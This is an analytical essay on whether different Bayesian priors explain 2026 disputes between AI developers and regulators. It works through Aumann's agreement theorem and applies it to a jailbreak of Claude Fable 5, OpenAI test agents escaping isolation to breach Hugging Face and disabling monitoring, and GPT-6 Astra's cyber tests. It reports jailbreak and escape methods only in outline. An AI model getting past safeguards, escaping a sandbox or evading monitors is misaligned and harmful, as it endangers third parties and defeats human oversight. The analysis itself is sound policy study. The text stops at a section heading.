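# Agreeing to Disagree About Frontier AI Risk: Do Different Priors Explain Disputes Between Developers and Regulators?

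## Priors, test results and Aumann's agreement theorem

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable models of the day, run evaluations before release, and government bodies in the United States and Britain run their own. Two competent parties can read the same test report and reach very different estimates of the probability that the model is dangerous.

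Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge between them, then those current probabilities are equal, even if the two have seen different evidence. So when a developer and a government openly stand by different probabilities, at least one condition of the theorem has failed. They may have started from different priors. Their current probabilities may not yet be common knowledge in the strict sense the theorem requires, because one side still has something to learn from what the other has announced. Or one of them may be reasoning badly or not stating what it really believes.

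### Bayes' rule in odds form

A party's prior is the probability it gives to a claim before seeing the evidence in question, and its posterior is the probability it gives after updating on that evidence. Bayes' rule connects the two, and it is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is then a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

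The likelihood ratio is the probability of the test result if the model is dangerous divided by its probability if the model is safe. Suppose a hypothetical evaluation for a dangerous capability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, flags a dangerous model 80% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 80/10, or 8, and a clean result has a ratio of 20/90, or about 0.22. If a party starts with a 10% prior that the model is dangerous, a flag moves its odds from 1 to 9 to 8 to 9, which is a posterior of 47.1%. A clean result lowers its probability to 2.4%.

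Two other readers can see the same flag and reach different posteriors without making any arithmetic mistakes. One started at 1% and ends at 7.5%. The other started at 10% but thinks the test raises false alarms on 40% of safe models, so the flag has a likelihood ratio of only 2 and the posterior is 18.2%.

The second of these readers seems to have the usual prior and to differ only in their opinion of the test. In Aumann's setting that still counts as a different prior, because a prior is a probability distribution over everything relevant, including how tests behave on dangerous and safe models. Sharing one therefore requires far more than making the same first guess about this model. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes the same point in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) about popular attempts to avoid the theorem's conclusion, such as saying that two sides may weigh the evidence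 by different criteria or understand an ambiguous sentence differently. If they had a common prior, they would already assign the same probabilities to all the ways of weighing the evidence or reading the sentence.

### Who tests and who can restrict

The developer usually has the most test results, but it is rarely the only party with any. Before the launch of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's own teams, several private organisations, the US government and the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). These groups did not necessarily see the same results.

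The main civilian tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May 2026 CAISI agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) cites a spokesperson confirming that CAISI's 2024 partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continue on updated terms. CAISI can also test models after release, and developers may give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Testing a model without its safeguards measures what someone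 could do after getting past them, while testing the released model also measures whether anyone can get past them. Two parties who each estimate "the probability that the model is dangerous" may therefore be estimating the probability of different events.

CAISI tests models by agreement with the companies, and UK AISI tests models but does not license them. The Commerce Department can also restrict them. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the Fable and Mythos models, including to foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes this step as unprecedented. Anthropic concluded that it had to switch off both models for every customer to comply. The legal basis is most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according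 to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Under that act the department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence, as it had often done for chip exports to China.

By contrast, an executive order issued the same month disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models, though Just Security notes that it also creates much of what a mandatory regime would need. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Lawfare, citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government puts the order into effect. The tests continue. In August the administration finalised a voluntary framework that asks companies to show it powerful new models before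 release, as CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The government had still not published the framework in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a de facto licensing system.

The theory can treat the public side as one agent, "the regulator". In practice, the people who ran the tests and the people who sign the letter may work in different offices, and they may not share one posterior either.

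### Information partitions and common knowledge

Aumann's theorem represents what each party knows using the set Ω of all possible states of the world. Each state specifies whether the model is dangerous, what the developer's test showed and what the regulator's test showed. A party's information partition divides Ω into cells that do not overlap. The party knows which cell contains the true state but cannot tell the states in that cell apart. A developer whose only evidence is one test with two possible results has a partition with two cells, one for "flag" and one for "clean".

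A party knows an event when its cell lies entirely inside that event. The developer who saw a flag knows that its test gave a flag, but does not know that the model is dangerous, because the developer's cell still contains states in which the flag was a false alarm.

Common knowledge is a much stronger condition, which requires that everyone knows the event, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose the developer emails its probability to an official, who reads the email but does not reply. Both sides know the number, but the developer does not know that the official knows it, so the second requirement fails. If the official replies, the developer knows, but now the official cannot be sure that the reply arrived. Announcing the number with both parties in the room avoids these problems.

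Partitions make it possible to identify common knowledge without checking every link in an infinite chain. The procedure starts with the true state and adds every state that the developer cannot tell apart from it. It then adds every state that the regulator cannot tell apart from any of those, and continues alternating between the two parties until there are no new states to add. The resulting set is a cell of the meet, the finest partition coarser than both parties' partitions. Aumann showed that an event is common knowledge exactly when it contains this whole cell.

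### The theorem and its proof

Let A be the event "the model is dangerous". Suppose a developer and a regulator share a prior P over the set of possible states Ω, and every cell of their information partitions has positive probability. If it is common knowledge that the developer's posterior for A is a and the regulator's is b, then a = b.

In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis recall that when they came across the result as students in 1977, neither they nor their adviser Kenneth Arrow could believe it. The proof nevertheless takes only a few lines. This version follows the survey by Bonanno and Nehring (1997), also called *Agreeing to Disagree*.

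Let M be the cell of the meet that contains the true state. By construction M consists of whole developer cells, say D₁ to Dₖ, with nothing left over. The developer's posterior is common knowledge, so it must be a in every one of these cells and not just in the true one. Hence

P(A and Dᵢ) = a × P(Dᵢ) for every i.

Summing these equations over all the cells in M gives P(A and M) = a × P(M), so a = P(A given M). M also consists of whole regulator cells, and the regulator's posterior is b in each of them, so the same calculation gives b = P(A given M), and therefore a = b.

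If a party would say 30% whichever of several things it had learned, an outsider who knows only that it learned one of them should also say 30%. At M, both parties are in effect giving the estimate such an outsider would.

The proof also shows where the common prior is needed. If the developer uses a prior P and the regulator a different prior Q, the additions still give a = P(A given M) and b = Q(A given M), but these need not be equal. The argument does not, however, require either party to know what the other's evidence was.

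The theorem extends from beliefs to actions only if the two sides also share a decision procedure, a rule that takes them from what they know to what they do. Bonanno and Nehring describe this extension, by Cave and by Bacharach, with a story about two detectives from the same police school who work on the same murder and exchange no clues. Once it is common knowledge whom each intends to arrest, they arrest the same person, because the school taught them the same procedure. A company that would lose revenue by holding a model back and a department that would answer for an attack do not share a decision procedure, so they could agree on exactly 16.5% and still disagree about the release.

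### A worked example with a common prior

In this example, each side privately runs its own version of the invented test described earlier. Both start with a 10% prior that the model is dangerous. Each test flags a dangerous model 80% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, and the two tests' errors are independent given whether the model is dangerous. Both sides know all of this and know that the other knows it. Four pairs of results are possible.

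| Developer's result | Regulator's result | Probability of the pair | Probability of the pair with a dangerous model | Probability of danger given the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Flag | 7.3% | 6.4% | 87.7% |
| Flag | Clean | 9.7% | 1.6% | 16.5% |
| Clean | Flag | 9.7% | 1.6% | 16.5% |
| Clean | Clean | 73.3% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Suppose the developer gets a flag and the regulator gets a clean result. The developer's posterior is then 47.1% and the regulator's is 2.4%. This does not contradict Aumann's theorem, because neither knows the other's posterior yet. The relevant cell of the meet is all of Ω, and the developer's posterior is not constant across it because it would have been 2.4% after a clean result.

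Then the developer announces 47.1%. Only a flag could have produced that figure, so the regulator learns the developer's result without seeing the report. It combines the flag with its own clean result and moves from 2.4% to 16.5%. When it announces 16.5%, the developer can infer that the regulator's result was clean, since two flags would have led the regulator to announce 87.7%. The developer then moves from 47.1% to 16.5%, and neither estimate changes again. If both had announced their first posteriors simultaneously, they would have reached the same figure.

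The agreed figure of 16.5% comes from multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 8 for the flag and by 2/9 for the clean result. Splitting the difference between 47.1% and 2.4% would have been an error, giving almost 25%.

In the example, the developer should expect the regulator's reply to match, on average, the number the developer has just announced, and real disputes seem to lack this feature. When the developer announces 47.1%, its own flag implies a 43% chance that the regulator also has a flag and will answer 87.7%, and a 57% chance that the regulator has a clean result and will answer 16.5%. The weighted average of the two answers is 47.1%. This holds in general. Aaronson credits the result to Robin Hanson and illustrates it with Bob, who gives useful quantum computers by 2050 a 5% chance, and Alice, who gives them 90%. Once Alice has announced her estimate, she should expect Bob's next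 one to be 90% on average, rather than a small step up to 10%. A developer that publishes a low number while fully expecting a higher one from the regulator either doesn't meet the conditions of Aumann's theorem or doubts that the regulator believes what it publishes.

### How long agreement takes

Two announcements settled the example because each side could infer the other's test result from the probability it announced. With richer evidence, a probability reveals only part of what the speaker knows, so the exchange has to continue. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that, with a common prior and finite partitions, it always ends in agreement. An informative announcement rules out states for the listener, and since there are finitely many states, the announcements eventually stop being informative. From then on each side can predict what the other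 will say, so their posteriors are common knowledge and, by Aumann's theorem, equal.

The path to agreement can be odd. In an example from Bonanno and Nehring, two scientists agree that a proposition has a 75% chance of being true. They run different experiments and arrive at 86% and 71%. After exchanging these figures they hold 78% and 88%, so the scientist who was higher is now lower. After one more exchange both say 78%. The proposition in the example is false, so the experiments and conversation have moved two flawless reasoners slightly further from the truth. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that they will agree.

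Two parties can agree on a probability without using all their evidence. Suppose each privately sees one fair coin, and the event is that the two coins match. Each says 50%, as the other expected, so they agree at once. If they had told each other what they saw, they would have known whether the coins matched. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis acknowledge this gap between exchanging probabilities and exchanging information, but they show that such cases are rare, since with probability 1 their process reaches in one step the posterior that direct sharing would have produced. A regulator who can get the developer's raw results should still ask for them.

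Their other finding matters more for interpreting public disputes. For any number of rounds, they can construct a case in which both sides repeat the same two conflicting posteriors until the last step, then agree. In the later paper they give an example in which the first party says 75% and the second says 25%, both repeat their numbers, the first says 75% a third time, and the second switches to 75%. Each repetition gave the listener new information. In some of the possible states the speaker would have been certain by then and would have said 0% or 100%, so the listener could rule those states out.

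Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis derive a general theorem from this. Any finite list of alternating opinions could open a conversation between two perfect Bayesians with a common prior, unless one party claims complete certainty and the other does not immediately agree. So a record of a developer and a regulator disagreeing for months cannot by itself prove that their priors differ. One would also need to know something about the evidence each side held and what it could have learned from the other's statements.

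Aaronson suspected that "finitely many rounds" could mean a million, and set out to show that the length of the conversation keeps honest people from agreeing. He proved nearly the opposite. He asked only for approximate agreement, meaning that the two posteriors come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ under the shared prior. This takes at most 1/(δε²) messages. Getting within 25 percentage points with probability 75% takes at most 64 messages, and getting within 10 points with probability 90% takes at most 1,000. The bound does not depend on how much either side knows, so it is the same for a developer with a terabyte of test logs as for one with a single page.

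The proof of the bound tracks the square of each party's estimate, averaged over the shared prior. As long as the two estimates differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message raises the larger of the two averages by more than δε². Estimates lie between 0 and 1, so neither average can exceed 1, and there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages. Messages of two bits each are enough, though the bound then has a larger constant. In each message, a party says only whether its estimate is well above, well below or close to that of an imaginary onlooker who shares the prior and hears the whole exchange but has no evidence of his own. Aaronson extends the bound to larger groups, where the number of messages grows with the number of parties and with how indirectly they are connected. This is closer to the actual situation, which involves a company, two testing institutes and a department.

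He concedes that his procedure for realistic reasoners is impractical, because its computing time is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). He also acknowledges that agreement is probable only according to the shared prior. If that prior is badly wrong about the world, the true state may be one of those it rates as improbable, in which the parties continue to disagree. He adds that the parties may come close to agreeing for many rounds and then disagree violently in the next.

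*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) proves that this last problem disappears, and that agreement implies accuracy, when the two sides' information satisfies a condition called rectangle substitutes. Roughly, each side's evidence must be less informative the more of the other side's evidence one already has. The two coins are far from meeting this condition, since either coin is uninformative without the other. Two test suites for the same capability plausibly come close to meeting it.

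*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies two agents who take turns naming the action they expect to be best, instead of exchanging probabilities. The amount of communication they need can be arbitrarily large, even in problems of low complexity. Most of what a developer and a government tell each other in public takes this form, such as "We are releasing it" or "suspend access."

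### What the theorem assumes

The theorem and the results on exchanging posteriors rest on the following assumptions:

1. Both parties have the same prior over all relevant states, including how reliable the tests are.
2. Both update by Bayes' rule, without slips and without discarding the evidence they dislike.
3. Each knows what the other might have learned in each possible state, though not what it did learn. Without this the regulator could not have read a flag off the figure 47.1%. Aaronson defends the assumption by counting the parties' own states of mind as part of the state of the world.
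4. Their posteriors are common knowledge. It is not enough that each side happens to know the other's number.
5. The posteriors concern the same event. "This model can find serious software flaws" and "releasing this model will lead to serious harm" are different events.
6. When they exchange posteriors, they report them candidly and each believes the other's report. A number chosen for its effect on customers or on Congress does not reveal the evidence behind it.
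7. The exchange runs long enough to finish.

The parties can repair most of these failures by talking more, or more honestly. They can define the event, share the logs, explain the tests and keep exchanging estimates. Faulty reasoning is harder to correct, but someone could still identify the mistake. If the two sides have different priors, they can do all of this, make no mistakes, and still assign different probabilities to the event.

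## Disputes of 2026 over what test results meant

In June 2026, US officials and Anthropic drew opposite conclusions from the same report by Amazon researchers, and the public lost access to Anthropic's newest model for more than two weeks. In November, California sued OpenAI over a break-in that the state said the company should have foreseen. In December, a British government institute and OpenAI agreed on how dangerous two models' hacking skills were.

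### The release of Fable 5 and the directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. It offered Fable 5 for general use, with what Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied to a model. These include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests or answers that look harmful. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and the government had not objected.

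On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about its researchers' report. The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and its main cloud provider, so it stood to lose money if the government acted. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, but Axios did not report what they said.

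Officials spent hours early on Friday trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", which it did not explain. The Commerce Department's directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Its licence requirement led Anthropic to switch both models off, and users had lost access by about 10 p.m. After learning that export controls were coming, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and colleagues told officials that the bypass was fairly simple, that other models could produce the same results, and that it did not reveal a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems.

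### What each side said the report showed

In its public statement that evening, Anthropic called the finding a "narrow potential jailbreak". A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic argued that a narrow one was unsurprising, because it had said at launch that it probably could not make any model immune to every jailbreak. It had also set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, so a narrow jailbreak might only let a user do something harmless. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, would be the worrying result, and no tester had found one. In Bayesian terms, Anthropic was claiming that the report had a likelihood ratio close to 1, because someone would soon have found a narrow jailbreak whether or not the safeguards were good enough.

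Anthropic also argued that this jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. It said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. She thought the researchers had asked the model the kind of questions that defenders normally ask. Moussouris is an outside expert, but Anthropic showed her the report.

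Anthropic objected to the remedy as well as to the officials' reading of the test results. It wrote that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no frontier developer could release anything new. This argument is about the decision threshold, the probability of danger above which a party would rather hold a model back than release it. Someone could accept the officials' estimate of the danger and still agree with Anthropic on this point.

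Officials made a different comparison. Sources told Axios that Amazon had reached portions of Mythos that pose a national security threat. One official said the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On this reasoning, it hardly matters that GPT-5.5 can find the same flaws. Someone who gets past its safeguards gains at most GPT-5.5's capabilities, while the model behind Fable 5's safeguards can, by Anthropic's own account, find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Officials had been growing more worried since Anthropic itself warned about Mythos earlier in the year, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

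The two sides largely agreed about what the underlying model could do, but disagreed about whether Amazon's report was a sign that the safeguards would fail to contain it. That disagreement could lead to very different estimates of the risk even from the same prior. In an example with invented numbers, both sides start with a 10% probability that Fable 5 is "dangerous", meaning that attackers can get Mythos-level help out of it. If Anthropic thought that researchers would find a narrow jailbreak within days in 95% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones, the likelihood ratio would be 1.06 and its probability would rise to 10.5%. If officials thought that the figures were 80% and 20%, the ratio would be 4 and their probability would rise to 30.8%.

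Much of the officials' criticism concerned Anthropic's reaction. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had been "overly confident", and that none of this would have happened if it had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. On 14 June, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, by the Fox Business reporter Lawrence (2026), cited a senior official who said much the same.

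A developer's reaction to a warning can be evidence. If officials expected a careful company to pause while it investigated, Anthropic's refusal gave them a reason to think it would also mishandle a more serious jailbreak. Anthropic knew why it had refused, so it would have learned nothing from the refusal. The refusal that Friday could therefore have widened the gap between the two sides' estimates, even though both were discussing the same report.

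### The joint review and the end of the controls

Over the next two weeks Anthropic reviewed the report and its evidence with the government, Amazon and other partners. On 30 June it reported that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic also tested whether models could reproduce the one exploit demonstration, which it had not mentioned in its statement of 12 June. All eight models it tested did so: those three, GPT-5.4, and four other Claude models going back to Haiku 4.5.

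This is strong evidence that the jailbreak, as Amazon's researchers used it, gave an attacker nothing new, but weaker evidence about what else the researchers could have got from Fable 5. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but how strongly the evidence supports that conclusion depends on how hard anyone had tried to push the technique further. If Amazon's researchers stopped after a few simple results, their report would have been much the same whether the model was well or badly protected.

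Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier to stop the technique, and reported that it worked in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the eight models that had reproduced the exploit. If Anthropic was right about the report, the new classifier removed very little danger. But it addressed the officials' complaint by showing that the company would act on a warning.

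The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was publicly available again the next day. According to Anthropic, the models' developer, CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That verdict is surprising, because CAISI's parent department had sent the directive while the old safeguards were in place.

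The government's account is much less detailed. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, but the officials who explained the decision to reporters did so anonymously. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks" in the models. He added on social media that the government had worked with the company for two weeks to "analyze and approve Fable 5". ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* quotes both remarks. Neither remark includes a test result or a position on what Amazon's report had shown.

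The two sides held different evidence for part of the dispute, and the following table sets out what each is known to have had.

| Date | Anthropic | US officials |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June: release | Results of thousands of hours of attacks on the safeguards, with no universal jailbreak | Notice of the release, and whatever government testers had found in their share of those attacks |
| 11 June: evening | Nothing new that either side has described | Amazon's report and the first calls from other companies |
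| 12 June: directive | Officials' spoken description, a demonstration of the technique, a report it believed to be the basis of the directive, and a first comparison with other public models | Amazon's report, calls from at least five other companies, and Anthropic's objections |
| 30 June: controls lifted | Amazon's report, the tests on eight other models, and results for the new classifier | Amazon's report, the joint review, and CAISI's tests of the old and new safeguards |

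It is hard to tell whether officials had changed their minds about the June report when they lifted the controls on 30 June. By then the model had a new classifier and Anthropic had promised them earlier access to its future models, so they could have lifted the controls while still believing they had been right on 12 June. Anthropic partly blamed the lack of an agreed scale for the severity of a jailbreak, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

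Officials were cautious about OpenAI as well as Anthropic. On 26 June, OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, it would temporarily offer its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to customers the government had approved, ABC News reported.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

Within weeks GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in a more serious incident. In July, according to City & State PA (2026), OpenAI was testing the cyber capabilities of that model and a more capable unreleased one in an environment meant to be isolated. Agents running on the models reached the internet and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July and called it an unprecedented cyber incident. In August a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from the company.

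California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its safeguards. He wants a court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press). In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's office describes an attack that lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. The office rejects talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

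Whether the attack was foreseeable depends on what the developer should have believed beforehand. Judging that requires setting aside the fact that the attack happened and asking what probability the evidence available before July supported. An event that happens may still have been very unlikely, and a developer may have been careless even if nothing went wrong.

The answer also depends on whether one considers a single test or a year of testing. Suppose a developer runs 500 tests of this kind in a year, each with an independent 0.5% chance of ending in a breakout. The developer can truthfully call each test low-risk, but the chance of at least one breakout during the year is about 92%, so an attorney general could truthfully call a breakout predictable.

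Bonta argues that OpenAI knew its models had advanced hacking abilities and behaved unpredictably, that it deliberately removed or left out safeguards during testing, and that the test environment had exploitable flaws. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other parties' resources. This allegation matters most for foreseeability. Such signs would have a very high likelihood ratio, so even someone who started out confident that the environment was secure should have changed their mind after seeing them.

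However, "ignored" and "missed" describe different failures. If OpenAI saw the signs and carried on, it failed to update on evidence it had. If it missed them, its low estimate may have been reasonable given what it knew, and its fault was in not looking. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face, which Bonta treats as proof of alarming gaps in OpenAI's monitoring.

He also cites later evidence, including OpenAI's statement to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These cases make the July attack foreseeable only to the extent that the company knew about them, or should have, before July. The same caution applies to OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring, and to its research report a month later that more capable models are harder to supervise. Both are good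 reasons to worry about OpenAI's next test, but they are weaker evidence of what it should have expected in July.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, answered that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He told Boone that since the attack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and built a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions. His reply mainly concerns fairness and what the company has done since the attack, and it does not address what OpenAI should have believed in early July. Part of it could even help Bonta, because if every major lab had already identified the problem by then, OpenAI could hardly have been surprised by it.

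Bonta makes his allegations "based on information and belief" and says that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and a few dozen redacted messages. By his own account, then, he has not seen most of the evidence he accuses the company of misjudging.

### An agreement about GPT-6 Astra

Two weeks after the suit, UK AISI published a test result for newer OpenAI models, and this time the public body and the company agreed. The test used Zero Energy, the hardest of the institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) explains that, unlike the small, weakly defended network that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to beat in April, Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in.

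GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Both successful models did original security research during their runs, which the institute had not seen before, according to CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

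The institute said the results supported OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cybersecurity. Under the definition OpenAI had published, a model is Critical if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems and build working exploits for them. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. Zero Energy comes close to testing this second ability.

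The match is not perfect. Thesis9 points out that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Other tests had more mixed results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes tests in which the model had to attack real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated Hard, against 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any in the Elite class. A company that wanted to resist the Critical rating could have cited this evidence.

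OpenAI did not resist the Critical rating, which it had already given GPT-6 Astra before UK AISI confirmed it. While Astra was still in development, the company wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level and had increased its security accordingly. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI then released Astra as its first model to reach that threshold.

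The two also agreed on a narrower question than the one Anthropic and the US government had been arguing over. UK AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off and warned that the results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as in public use. Its finding was about capability, which is a separate question from whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough to justify a release.

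### What an explanation has to fit

Different priors, private information, different stakes and strategic talk could each account for some of this. A good explanation has to fit all of the following facts:

1. Both sides accepted that the models were very good at hacking, even in the two disputes. They clashed over whether safeguards or a test environment would contain the models, over what the developer should have expected, and over what to do.
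2. They argued in words such as "narrow", "threat" and "foreseeable", and through what they did. None of the statements on either side gives a probability of harm, so the size of any gap between their posteriors is a matter of inference.
3. A day of direct talks in June failed to settle the Fable 5 dispute, and eighteen days later the government lifted the controls. Anthropic still held to its reading of Amazon's report, and Lutnick did not disown the officials' reading.
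4. Each side had evidence that the other lacked. US officials had heard from at least five companies besides Amazon, and OpenAI has records of incidents that California is still trying to obtain.
5. US officials objected to Anthropic's attitude as well as to the test result, and lifted the controls after the company changed what it did.
6. Anthropic played down a finding that threatened a model already on sale. OpenAI gave its own models an alarming rating before UK AISI published its result, though such a rating also advertises how capable a model is.
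7. In December there was a published definition to apply, and UK AISI's conclusion did not force OpenAI to do anything. In June there was no agreed scale of severity, and the officials' conclusion took a product away from its users.

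## The view that lasting disagreement shows private information or faulty reasoning

Most economic models of people with different information rest on the common prior assumption, which holds that everyone starts from the same prior, so their beliefs differ only because their information does. Anyone who treats this assumption as a standard of rationality will attribute the lasting disputes of 2026 between developers and regulators to private information or faulty reasoning, not different priors.

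### Harsanyi's lottery

The assumption entered game theory as a way to get around a technical problem. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, considered two companies that compete on price without knowing each other's costs. Each company's best price depends on what it expects its rival's costs to be, on what it thinks the rival expects its costs to be, and so on without end.

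Harsanyi replaced this endless series of beliefs with a single lottery. Before play starts, chance draws a "type" for each player, which covers its costs, its resources and what it knows about its rival. Every player knows the odds of the lottery but sees only its own type, and uses both to work out the probabilities of the other players' types. The four pairs of test results in the earlier example form a small lottery of this kind, with "flag" and "clean" as the types. Harsanyi described the odds as those a "properly informed" outside observer would give, meaning someone who has all the information the players have in common and none that is private to any of them.

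Harsanyi called a game "inconsistent" if the players' beliefs could not all come from a single lottery. These are the games without a common prior at issue here. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III*, he extended his theory to them, but argued that theorists should use a consistent model unless they have special reasons not to. This advice about building models puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to explain a dispute by different priors, but it is not evidence about how companies and officials think.

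### Aumann's defence of a shared prior

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, asked why economists let each person have their own tastes but not their own probabilities. He answered that tastes are inherently personal. Nobody can sensibly hire an expert to find out what they ought to like, but people do ask experts for probabilities and criticise one another for wishful thinking. A developer that pays outsiders to attack its safeguards likewise treats the danger as something it could be wrong about.

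Aumann accepted that people with different information may hold different probabilities, but he saw no rational basis for a difference between people "who have always been fed precisely the same information". Lederman (2014), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, quotes him writing in 1998 that differences in probabilities "should reflect differences in information only". It follows that a developer should not give its own tests extra weight just because its own staff ran them. *Agreeing to disagree politically* calls this "epistemic impartiality".

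Aumann also pointed out that a theory predicts little once it allows different priors. He described a two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. With a common prior, both players should choose their safest move, and one of them wins 1 from the other. With different priors, each can expect to win 3 on average, because each is confident of outguessing the other. In a wide class of two-player games, different priors can let both players expect almost the highest payoff the game offers.

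Priors can be chosen to fit any dispute. Economists may care about this mainly because they want sharp results, but it also matters for explaining disputes. If someone explains a dispute over a model by saying that the company's prior was 5% and the government's was 20%, they could have explained any other dispute by choosing other numbers. The explanation needs some evidence about the priors that doesn't come from the dispute itself.

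The weakest part of Aumann's position is its broad definition of information. In the abstract of *Correlated Equilibrium as an expression of Bayesian Rationality*, he includes experience, upbringing and genetic makeup. If a cheerful temperament counts as information, no two people ever have the same information, and no disagreement could count against the common prior assumption. But a difference in temperament doesn't always justify a difference in estimates. If an engineer would be just as cheerful whether or not the model was dangerous, the cheerfulness has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not affect anyone's estimate of the danger, including the engineer's own.

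### Hanson's argument from the origins of priors

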